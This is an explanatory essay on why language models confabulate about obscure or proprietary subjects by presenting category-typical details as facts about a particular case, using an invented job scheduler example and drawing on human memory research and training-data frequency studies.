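# Schema-driven confabulation in language models on obscure and proprietary subjects

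## What schema-driven confabulation is and how to recognise it

Schema-driven confabulation is an error that language models make on subjects they have little or no information about. When a user asks about a particular thing, such as a rare disease or a company's internal software, the model describes what is usual for things of that kind as though it were information about the thing itself. It often softens the answer with "likely" or "typically". The answer may be true, because particular things are often ordinary examples of their kind, but it isn't supported by any information about the case.

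### Where a model's answers come from

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks a token, and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such a model in stages. During pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network, whenever the model makes a mistake. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents. During post-training, developers turn the base model into one that answers questions by training it further on selected examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

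A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without documents or search. Researchers measure it by testing the model without web access. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, includes a set of questions for this purpose. Wikipedia supports every answer in the set, so each fact was probably in the model's training data.

A model may be unable to recall a fact that appeared in its training data, and the problem is worst for the long tail of facts and entities that each appear there rarely. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that preceded it in the source, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini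 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without a written reasoning step they failed to recall 25–33%. For these models, the gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points in encoding but often more than 25% in recall. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

So a wrong answer about a rare disease does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. But these facts came from Wikipedia, and many others are much more obscure. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) takes its 1,094 questions from web text that training-data selection usually filters out.

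A proprietary domain is different because only private material documents it, and a public model has not trained on that material. In the terms of Calderon and colleagues' title, the shelf is empty. Further reasoning can produce a better guess about an in-house tool, but it cannot retrieve a fact the model never learned. Many products, such as ChatGPT, wrap the model in a larger system with web search. Search helps with the rare disease, but not with the in-house tool unless the company connects its own documents.

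### Schemas, hedges and two words for the error

A schema is general knowledge of what things or events of a kind are usually like. The term comes from psychology, where a standard example is a restaurant visit. *Schema representations in distinct brain networks support narrative memory* describes the expected sequence, in which people get seated, order food and eat. Anyone with this schema could give a passable account of a dinner they never attended. For a language model, "schema" is shorthand for regularities learned from many texts about similar things. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) compare a model that fills an information gap with a person whose general schemas have replaced detailed recollection. They say the similarity is in observable behaviour and the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

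A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a statement as uncertain, such as "likely", "typically" or "I think". Abstention means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Between the two, a model can omit details or ask a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists both, alongside hedging, as ways to signal uncertainty.

"Hallucination" is the usual name for fluent model output that is false or unsupported, but several medical authors dislike the term. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing a false memory without intent to deceive. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also objects that "hallucination" implies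 an error of perception. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that "confabulation" is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and that healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct everyday memories. They admit that the term is still a metaphor borrowed from psychiatry.

Researchers use the word "confabulation" in different senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes does not, under identical instructions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite pattern, a confident error that persists however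 the question is rephrased. The difference matters for guesses drawn from a schema, because a model may well give the same typical value every time. If that value is wrong and the model states it confidently, the model is confabulating in Kim and colleagues' sense but not in the other.

Authors also disagree about how to classify hedged guesses. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, defines confabulation as "confidently stated" false content, which on a plain reading excludes anything prefaced with "probably". Kim and colleagues put answers like "I am not sure but maybe ..." in a separate class with abstentions. In their audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from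 expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

Confabulation is best understood here in its broad sense, as a false or unfounded statement produced to fill a gap in knowledge or memory, without intent to deceive. It is schema-driven when the model offers what is typical of a category as if it were information about the particular case. A statement still counts if it is hedged or happens to be correct. A model that repeats an error from its training data is not confabulating. De Boer and colleagues would call it misinformed, since there was no gap to fill.

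### An invented example: the job scheduler

In this fictional example, a small freight firm has written its own job scheduler, a program that starts tasks such as nightly reports, and named it Tidewheel. An employee asks a public model, which has no access to the firm's files, how Tidewheel retries failed jobs. The reply below has four sentences, each of a different kind.

| Kind of statement | Sentence in the invented reply | Where one would check it |
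|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | "Exponential backoff means waiting longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four." | Any textbook on the subject |
| Open statement about the category | "Many job schedulers use it, to avoid overloading a service that is already in trouble." | The documentation of a range of schedulers |
| Hedged claim about the particular | "Tidewheel likely uses exponential backoff, typically with three attempts." | Tidewheel's code or settings |
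| Unhedged claim about the particular | "It then moves the job to a dead-letter queue, where an operator can inspect it." | Tidewheel's code or settings |

The definition of exponential backoff is correct, but it teaches an employee nothing about Tidewheel. The sentence about the dead-letter queue (a holding area for work that has failed for good) is the easiest to judge. The model had no grounds for it, and if Tidewheel has no such queue, the employee may waste time looking for one.

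The sentence about many job schedulers is honest because the model was trained on plenty of text about schedulers in general, and that text supports everything in the sentence. It can also be useful, because it gives an employee new to the subject a term to search for in the code.

"Tidewheel likely uses exponential backoff, typically with three attempts" has the same technical content and modest tone as the equivalent statement about schedulers, and it rests on the same evidence, namely what other schedulers do. Only the grammatical subject has changed, from schedulers to Tidewheel. The word "typically" helps to hide the change because it can mean either that schedulers typically make three attempts or that Tidewheel makes three attempts on most occasions. The second reading is a claim about how one program behaves, which someone might make after watching it run. "Likely" conveys how strong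 the evidence is but not what the evidence is. A customer told that the fault is likely the alternator would want to know whether the mechanic has listened to the engine or has only heard the make of the car.

A better reply would keep nearly all of the content. It would say that the model has no information about Tidewheel, that many schedulers use exponential backoff with a small number of attempts, and that the retry settings in Tidewheel's configuration will show whether it does the same. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, expect something close to this from a cooperative speaker. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers in conversation try to be as informative as required while asserting only what they know. When the two aims conflict, a speaker can retreat to something less specific. For example, someone who does not know where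 the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can still truthfully say "in his hometown".

Srinivas and colleagues tested whether language models make this retreat. They took sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", replaced the real name with an invented one of similar background, and had the models continue them. The continuations were overwhelmingly specific for both real and invented people. The researchers then compared the probabilities of ready-made endings. The larger models gave a higher probability to a wrong specific ending than to a correct general one, while the smaller models tended to do the opposite. All the models came from the Pythia family, which is old and small (12 billion weights at most), and the task was to complete sentences rather than to answer a user. The experiment therefore concerns unhedged specific claims, and doesn't show how often a current assistant would write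 "likely" instead.

### Signs in the text

A reader who can't check the facts can still look for signs of confabulation in the answer itself. The most telling sign is that every detail would fit any member of the category. A reader can test for this by replacing Tidewheel with the name of another scheduler and seeing whether any sentence becomes odd. In the invented reply, none does. Similarly, an answer might say that a rare metabolic disorder "usually appears in childhood" and that "management is supportive", which would fit many other disorders.

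*In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) documents such details in software, in an attempt to reconstruct the tools that gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, had learnt to use in training. In its written descriptions, the model gave each tool between 3 and 10 plausible parameters, including "encoding", "case_sensitive" and "recursive". They are options one would expect on a tool that reads or searches files, but the model never used them when it called the tools.

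Another sign is the lack of a named source. The definition of exponential backoff hardly needs one, but a claim about Tidewheel has to come from a specific source, such as a settings file, a manual page or a colleague. Models also fabricate references, so the reader still has to open the cited document and check that it supports the claim.

The last sign is that the answer never says the model has no information on the case itself. Such admissions can be rare even where the gap is obvious. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the stripped questions. Of the 471 answers they attempted, only 27 (5.7%) first stated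 an assumption or noted the missing context. A missing reference is not the same as an obscure subject, but in both cases an honest reply starts by saying what is missing.

Hedges are a poorer guide. In the same study, answers with a hedge were wrong more often than answers without one (64.0% against 40.2%), but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted only phrases like "I think" and "might" as hedges. They grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements in a middle class, so the sentence about Tidewheel's three attempts would have counted as unhedged, and the figures don't show how much a "likely" should worry the reader.

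An answer can also use the right vocabulary and still be wrong. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), researchers had people answer questions they did not know the answers to. One person, asked about the rules for a Roth IRA (an American retirement account), made up a flat 15% tax on withdrawals, yet every term in the answer belonged to financial regulation. Another explained the SQL command GROUP BY incorrectly, but the explanation followed exactly the same template as a correct one.

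These signs indicate where an answer probably came from, and so how much checking it needs, but they don't show that it is false. Tidewheel may be an ordinary scheduler, and in that case even a true description of it would still fit if another scheduler's name were swapped in.

### The case for guessing from the category

Inferring from the category is reasonable, and people do it all the time. An employee dealing with a failed scheduled job at two in the morning may well prefer a decent guess to "I don't know", which would leave out everything the model can offer about schedulers. Calderon and colleagues found that, after reasoning, models correctly recalled some facts they had apparently not encoded, and they name educated guessing as one possible explanation. Such cases were uncommon in their data, and they regard guessing as a less reliable way to reach an answer.

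Sui and colleagues go further and defend confabulation as a resource. They argue that people who lack information fill the gaps with a coherent story, which helps them make sense of things and communicate. As evidence, they show that hallucinated replies in three dialogue datasets read more like stories than truthful ones do. This is thin support for their case about language models, because the largest gap was in a dataset where people wrote the hallucinated replies. Those replies scored 0.620 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.518 for the truthful ones. In the dataset of ChatGPT output, the scores were 0.655 and 0.638. A coherent story is also less useful to someone repairing a scheduler than to a novelist.

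The guess is more often right when the category is uniform and the guess specifies little. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of in-house schedulers use exponential backoff and that 40% of those stop after three attempts. Then the "likely" in "Tidewheel likely uses exponential backoff" is justified. In "Tidewheel likely uses exponential backoff and stops after three attempts", "likely" seems to cover both details, but only 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of such schedulers have both. In-house tools may also be less typical than the published ones that fill the training data, since a firm often writes its own because nothing available suited it. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, guesses based on typical values will be wrong more often for in-house tools.

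The inference's usefulness doesn't justify wording it as a claim about Tidewheel. The employee gets the same help from a sentence about schedulers in general, and she also learns that she still has to check the settings.

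## How human memory fills gaps from schemas

People also fill gaps in their memory of a particular thing with what they know about its category. Psychologists have studied this for nearly a century, mostly in healthy people who read a story, look round a room or judge a size and later try to recall it. Neurologists have studied clinical confabulation, a more severe failure in patients with brain damage. A model's guess about Tidewheel has something in common with both, but more with the mistakes of healthy people.

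### A story and an office

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the best-known experiment in *Remembering* (1932). He had people read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and reproduce it from memory several times. According to Study Mind's *Bartlett (Memory)*, revision notes for students, 20 British participants read the story twice and recalled it 15 minutes later. Further attempts followed after delays of between 20 hours and almost ten years.

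In the story, two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in canoes invite them to join a raid. One of them goes. During the fighting he hears that he has been shot, feels nothing, and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

Bartlett's readers made the story more like the ones they knew. Canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces one reader's account, written after 20 hours, in which the changes go further. In the original, the man who stays behind says he might be killed and his relatives don't know where he is. In the reader's account, he refuses "on the ground of family ties". The ghosts have also switched sides to become the enemy, which makes the battle more conventional. But something black still comes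 out of the young man's mouth, so the reader kept at least one detail that no British schema would supply.

Bartlett published examples of what people recalled but no totals, and for decades nobody managed to repeat his result. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely. They tested people after 15 minutes, after a week, and, if they could still reach them, after six months. As time passed, people forgot more of the story and the proportion of distorted material increased. After long delays, they also added statements that were not in the story. Test spacing probably explains some of the earlier failures. When tests are close together, people's recall of this story improves from one to the next, and they forget more than they regain only when the intervals are long.

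Brewer and Treyens (1981) found the same kind of error in an everyday setting. According to *Chapter 6*, Van Selst's (2013) lecture slides on memory distortion, 30 students spent 35 seconds in an office and then, in another room, took a surprise test of what they had seen. Nine recalled books, although the office had none. The students also tended to leave out objects that were unexpected in an office, such as a skull.

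The result shows how often people fill a gap, but not how often this misleads them in daily life. The office had no books, so students who inferred them from the schema were wrong, though they would have been right in most real offices. Word-list experiments also leave out the expected item on purpose. People study words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later recall "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Tests that ask language models about invented names are similarly one-sided, since every specific answer is wrong.

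An idea from the psychologist David Rumelhart helps explain why the errors in these experiments are specific. *The Schema Spectrum*, by Samiei, Precup and Richards, recounts that Rumelhart described a schema in 1980 as a structure with slots. A schema for houses has slots for the number of bedrooms and the type of heating, and a particular house supplies the values. Early AI researchers gave such slots default values to use when information was missing. One of their programs could process a story about a man ordering food and infer that he had probably paid. A schema for job schedulers would have a slot for the retry method, with exponential backoff as an obvious default. The default is as specific as a real value, and nothing in the wording shows that it is a default.

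### Reconstruction as a weighted average

Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues gave this kind of gap-filling a mathematical form in 1991. They showed people a dot inside a circle and asked them to mark from memory where it had been. The marks drifted towards the middle of the quadrant that had held the dot. Huttenlocher and colleagues argued that the drift is a sensible use of information. Memory for the exact position is noisy, so a person who also takes into account where dots in that region usually lie will make smaller errors on average. Their account is Bayesian, which means that it combines prior knowledge with new evidence according to how reliable each is:

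estimate = w × trace + (1 − w) × category mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + trace variance)

The trace is the value remembered for the particular thing, and the trace variance measures how noisy that memory is. The prior variance measures how much members of the category differ from one another.

The weight w minimizes the average squared error across many items. Memory noise contributes w² × trace variance to that error, and the pull towards the mean contributes (1 − w)² × prior variance. The sum is smallest when w × trace variance equals (1 − w) × prior variance, and solving for w gives the formula.

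Suppose an angler tries to recall the length of a fish. Fish of that species average 30 cm, with a standard deviation (SD, the square root of the variance) of 10 cm, and the angler's memory alone gives 50 cm. If the memory also has an SD of 10 cm, the weight on the memory is w = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 40 cm. If the memory is vaguer, with an SD of 30 cm, then w = 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.1 and the estimate is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 cm.

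| Angler's memory | Weight on the memory (w) | Best estimate | SD of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 10 cm | 0.5 | 40 cm | 7.1 cm |
| SD 30 cm | 0.1 | 32 cm | 9.5 cm |
| None | 0 | 30 cm | 10 cm |

The last column, which shows the angler's uncertainty, matters as much as the estimates. With a vague memory, the uncertainty about this fish is almost as large as the variation in the whole species, and with no memory it is exactly as large. Nine-tenths of the weighting in the estimate of "about 32 cm" comes from other fish, even though it sounds like a recollection.

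The rule minimises error across the category, but it can increase error for unusual items. Suppose the fish was 50 cm long. With the clearer memory, the formula's typical error would be about 11 cm, slightly worse than the 10 cm from trusting memory alone. With the vaguer memory, the formula still does much better, with a typical error of about 18 cm against 30 cm. So relying on the category can help even with an atypical item if the memory is very poor. An angler with no memory of the fish would say 30 cm and be wrong by 20 cm.

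Pernille Hemmer and Mark Steyvers (2009) extended the model by asking which category people rely on. Their participants recalled the sizes of objects they had just seen, such as fruit and vegetables. Estimates for familiar objects moved towards the usual size of that object, while estimates for unfamiliar ones moved towards the average size of the broader category, such as fruit.

A public model asked about Tidewheel is like the angler with no memory, so w is 0. The formula still supports a guess, which would be the same for every in-house scheduler. But that guess comes with the full spread of values in the category, which a reply of only "three attempts" omits. The formula is a standard for judging the answer, and using it this way doesn't imply that a language model computes anything like w.

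### Confabulation after brain damage

Clinical confabulation is more serious than an ordinary memory error. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes patients who tried to leave the hospital to go to work, or tried to walk when half of their body was paralysed. Some believed that the hospital was an art exhibition. The patients felt strongly that they were right, resisted correction and acted on what they said.

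Confabulation has long been associated with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe loss of memory that usually follows heavy drinking and a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). It also occurs after strokes, head injuries and burst aneurysms. Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023), in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, trace attempts to classify it. In 1901 the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer separated dream-like confabulations from "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient covers a gap in memory, often with real memories from another time. The terms in common use today come from Michael Kopelman, who in 1987 distinguished provoked confabulation, which is a response to a question, from spontaneous confabulation, which arises without one.

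Kopelman thought provoked confabulation might be a normal response to a weak memory. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry* similarly argues that everyone reconstructs memories, and that reconstruction goes wrong when the trace is very weak, for example after a long delay. This fits the weighted average, where a small w means the answer comes mostly from general knowledge. Spontaneous confabulation seems to need a further fault, and Kopelman suggested frontal lobe damage on top of amnesia.

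The evidence linking confabulation to frontal damage is strong but not conclusive. In a review that Caetano and colleagues cite, 81% of confabulating patients had damage to the prefrontal cortex, most often in its ventromedial and orbitofrontal parts, on the lower and inner surface behind the forehead. But some patients confabulate without visible frontal damage, and some amnesic patients with frontal impairment do not confabulate.

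The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also appears to be important for schemas. Moscovitch, Moscovitch and Sheldon (2023), in *Neurocognitive Model of Schema-Congruent and -Incongruent Learning in Clinical Disorders*, propose that this region activates the relevant schema when someone starts to recall an event, then checks whether the emerging memory fits. The hippocampus supplies the details of the particular event. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, find a matching contrast between patients with damage to each region. People with hippocampal damage can often give their address or the name of their school but cannot picture a single moment from their past in detail. In one study they review, people with ventromedial prefrontal damage described single moments as fully as healthy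 people did, but in another, such patients struggled to recount how a whole event unfolded.

If the medial prefrontal cortex both activates schemas and checks memories, damage to it should have mixed effects on false memory, and some evidence suggests that it does. Van Kesteren and Meeter (2020), in *How to optimize knowledge construction in the brain*, report that patients with lesions there do not show the usual false recall on word lists. After studying "snow", "cold" and "dark", a healthy person may well falsely recall "winter", but these patients are less likely to. Yet damage to much the same area is associated with confabulation about one's own life. Schema-based false memories may therefore require a working schema system, while clinical confabulation occurs when the brain fails to screen what it retrieves.

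Most theories of clinical confabulation blame some form of faulty monitoring, although they disagree about where it fails. Triviño and colleagues describe the main candidates:

- In the reality-filtering account, patients cannot suppress memories that were relevant earlier but have no bearing on the present. A retired clerk might get up to go to the office because the old routine still seems current.
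- A group in Toronto proposes two possible failures. Either a fast, preconscious check attaches a feeling of rightness to the wrong memory, or a slower, deliberate check fails to reject it.
- In source-monitoring accounts, patients misjudge where a memory comes from, for example whether they saw something or only imagined it.
- A more recent account starts with too much processing of irrelevant information. This inflates the feeling of rightness until later checks no longer work.

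*Forms of confabulation* (2012) compared four kinds of confabulation in 29 amnesic patients and found signs of at least partly separate mechanisms. A single theory may therefore not explain them all. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* notes that researchers have not agreed on the causes, classification or even definition of confabulation.

These accounts also allow for confabulations that have little to do with schemas. The clerk's mistake is a real memory placed at the wrong time, and it could be particular to him. A model's list of plausible settings for Tidewheel is much more like the errors students made when recalling Brewer and Treyens's office.

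### Questions whose right answer is "I don't know"

An interviewer who wants to measure confabulation has to give the patient a chance to admit ignorance. Gianfranco Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery does this with questions that no one, or almost no one, could answer. The full version has 165 questions in eleven domains. Triviño and colleagues used a Spanish adaptation with 60, which also asks about last night's dinner, the patient's age and the meaning of ordinary words. Three of its seven categories have "I don't know" as the right answer:

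- "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" has an answer, but hardly anyone could remember it.
- "Who won the World Cup in 1977?" rests on a false premise, since there was no football World Cup that year.
- "What does 'adikapo' mean?" asks about a word that does not exist.

People can get these questions wrong by inventing an ordinary day, accepting a false premise or treating a made-up word as real. Tests that borrow the format for language models should keep the three cases separate. A question about Tidewheel's retry policy doesn't exactly match any of them, because the policy exists and someone at the freight firm knows it.

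Triviño and colleagues then tested whether feedback could reduce confabulation. Ten patients had nine sessions over three weeks, while ten others waited. In each session a patient studied 12 items, such as pictures, news stories or photographs of their own life, and recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist then pointed out every error and showed the original item again as proof. The instructions included "not answering is better than guessing". Both groups took the same tests before and after the three weeks, without feedback and on material not used in the treatment.

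| Average number per patient | Treated group, before and after | Waiting group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 → 8.1 | 29.9 → 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 → 42.6 | 20.9 → 22.0 |
| Non-responses | 26.3 → 22.3 | 29.5 → 19.2 |

Five patients from the waiting group later received the treatment, and their average fell to 11.0. Relatives also reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision. However, the trial was small and did not assign patients at random. Later patients were grouped by whether they lived in Granada, and the therapist knew who was in which group. Follow-up data cover only three patients at three months, one at nine months and one at eighteen.

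The row for non-responses is the most instructive for language models. The treated patients confabulated less by giving nearly twice as many correct answers, not by declining to answer more often. Presumably they attended better to the material or searched their memories more carefully, which could help because the therapist had just shown them the material. A model without access to the firm's files could not improve in the same way from feedback on its guesses about Tidewheel. It could only abstain more often or make more general statements.

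### Healthy people who claim to know invented terms

People without any memory disorder also claim knowledge they cannot have. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). The more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge of the invented terms they claimed.

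Two further experiments make it less likely that this correlation arises only because some people rate themselves highly on everything. In one, the researchers warned people that some biology terms on a list did not exist, and self-described experts still claimed more knowledge of the invented ones. In the other, they changed how expert people felt by giving them either an easy or a difficult geography quiz. Those who took the easy quiz were more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Monroe, Montana.

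Claiming to know "annualized credit" is closer to the model's situation than amnesia is, because nobody had ever learned what the term means. Both of its words are familiar from finance, and "Tidewheel job scheduler" likewise puts an unknown name next to a well-known category. But the participants only rated their knowledge and didn't have to define the terms, so the experiments demonstrate a false sense of knowing but don't show how people would have explained the terms.

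In other experiments, which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, healthy people explained why they preferred one item to another by giving plausible reasons that had not determined their choice. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites these experiments and suggests that a language model's explanations may be a "structural analog", since the model produces probable text without access to the causes it describes. The people in such experiments had at least made the choice themselves, while the model has no comparable contact with Tidewheel.

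### Carrying the measures over to models

Much of the writing on language models uses the word "confabulation" without drawing on the clinical research behind it. Sui and colleagues observe that computer scientists often treat it as another name for hallucination. A few researchers have tried to apply the psychology.

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) goes furthest, by turning Kopelman's two types into measurements. It starts from the fact that accuracy hides the kind of failure. A model that refuses two-thirds of questions and a model that invents answers to two-thirds of them can have the same score. The paper describes spontaneous confabulation as confident, elaborate and coherent, and provoked confabulation as a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. To separate them in model output, it uses three measures:

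- Token-level entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Low entropy stands for confident delivery.
- An elaboration ratio stands for the amount of supporting narrative.
- The gap between the confidence a model reports and its actual confidence stands for failed self-monitoring.

The experiment used 200 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, to questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. With reasoning turned off, the model refused 69% of the time and got 3% right. With reasoning turned on, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but it confabulated on 66% (29% classed as spontaneous and 37% as provoked). The automatic sorting into six categories agreed fairly well with hand labels for 50 answers (κ = 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

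The change from refusing to answering is large enough to take seriously for this model. If accuracy counts all questions, about one in ten of its attempts were correct without reasoning and about one in six with it, so reasoning helped somewhat but also replaced most of the refusals with wrong answers. However, 200 answers from one very small model are weak evidence about other models, and 50 labels are few for checking six categories. The experiment also does not cover private software, since trivia questions concern public facts.

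The clinical labels fit less well than the measurements. Clinicians call a confabulation "provoked" when it comes in response to a question, so every wrong answer to a TriviaQA question is provoked, however long and confident it is. The paper has in effect sorted wrong answers by style. This is still useful, since a long, confident error may do more harm than a short one, but it isn't evidence that the model has two disorders corresponding to Kopelman's two types.

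A fairer comparison would put people and models through the same task. In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation in Humans and LLMs*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose a task with ambiguous or misleading cues that force participants to check what comes to mind. They plan to record people's accuracy and reaction times and to give language models parallel tasks. They expect models to confabulate more when prompts are vaguer, but have no results yet.

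### How far the analogy holds

In the human experiments, people misremembered something they had experienced, whereas a public model has never had any information about Tidewheel. Bartlett's participants had read the story, and the students had sat in the office. Even the patient in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, whose confabulation extended from personal events to general knowledge, had presumably once known many of the facts she got wrong.

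Kim and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of model error. They connect confabulation with absent memory, as when a model lacks information from after its training, and use "semantic illusion" for errors that occur even though the model has the relevant information. An error about a rare disease could be either kind, because a model may fail to recall a fact it has encoded. Such a failure is closer to human forgetting than a guess about Tidewheel is.

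Samiei and colleagues draw a stronger parallel, arguing that schemas are only the abstract end of a continuum of knowledge and that language models, which arguably have nothing except a large store of general knowledge, behave in similar ways. When new information in a prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model sometimes keeps only the parts that match, or invents something that fits better. The researchers compare this with assimilation, Jean Piaget's term for reinterpreting an experience to suit an existing schema, as when a child calls every furry animal a dog. The comparison works well for a model that misreads a document, but it applies less directly to Tidewheel, where the model has no document.

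Šardi and Repovš say that current models lack the flexible checks people apply to their memories. That may be too simple, because Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found internal patterns associated with inventing facts about unknown entities. But these patterns are not the same as a damaged brain region, and the patients' strong feeling of being right has no established counterpart in a model.

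Similar answers are weak evidence of a similar process, even when both answers come from people. A student who lists books may have inferred them while looking round the office, inferred them later while trying to remember it, or guessed on the test. The lesion findings also support this, since damage that seems to reduce false recall on word lists is associated with more confabulation elsewhere. De Boer and colleagues were right to compare models and people only on observable behaviour.

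The weighted average can be used to test the analogy across many answers. If a model combined particular and general knowledge as people do, its estimates of a numerical property, such as a village's population, should move gradually towards the category average for villages that appear less often in the training data. A sudden switch from the correct number to a typical one would count against this blending and look more like a lookup that either succeeds or fails. A gradual shift would still not show that the model remembers as people do.

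## Why training leaves gaps and rewards filling them

Language models learn common facts well, rare facts badly and private facts not at all, so a public model has no information about Tidewheel. It answers anyway partly because pre-training rewards text that resembles the training data, whether or not it is true. Later training and testing also often reward attempting an answer more than admitting ignorance.

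### How accuracy depends on frequency

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of rarity by counting the training documents relevant to each question. For a question about where Dante was born, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

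People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost only a few, because the first model had done badly on them too. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question. Still, the retraining is good evidence that training on more relevant documents makes a model more accurate.

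*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular of its 14,000 questions, a version of GPT-3 scored 19% and a much smaller model, with 6 billion weights, scored 15%. The paper concluded that larger models mainly learn more of the popular facts.

Newer results partly revise that conclusion. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion weights) failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts they tested, compared with 23% for the largest (27 billion). The strongest models in the study had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but mainly had trouble recalling the rare ones.

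Many subjects are less well documented than anything in Wikipedia. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the scores best:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since 0.46 / 1.48 ≈ 0.31 and 10^0.31 ≈ 2, ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the model's size. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. It describes a correlation, and the number of works is only a stand-in for what the training data contained.

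The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need to be about 30 times as large to score 0.90 on the second topic.

The smallest models' failures closely resembled filling the slots of a schema. Qwen3 8B gave 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

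Frequency in the training data also varies by subject and by name. *Blind Men and the Elephant* asked models questions to which sources give two different answers. On average, models gave both answers to 38.7% of the questions about people, organisations and events, but to only 6.2% of those about consumer products and services. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model Pythia-12B was more accurate when its training data mentioned an entity more often, and also when the data used the name in the question more often. A model may therefore do worse when a user calls a rare disease by one of its less common names.

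### A frequency of zero

A proprietary fact is the extreme case because it appears in no public training document. Kandpal and colleagues came close to testing this case, but they discarded questions with no relevant documents as probable counting errors. In Smith and colleagues' formula, the score approaches zero as S approaches zero, regardless of model size.

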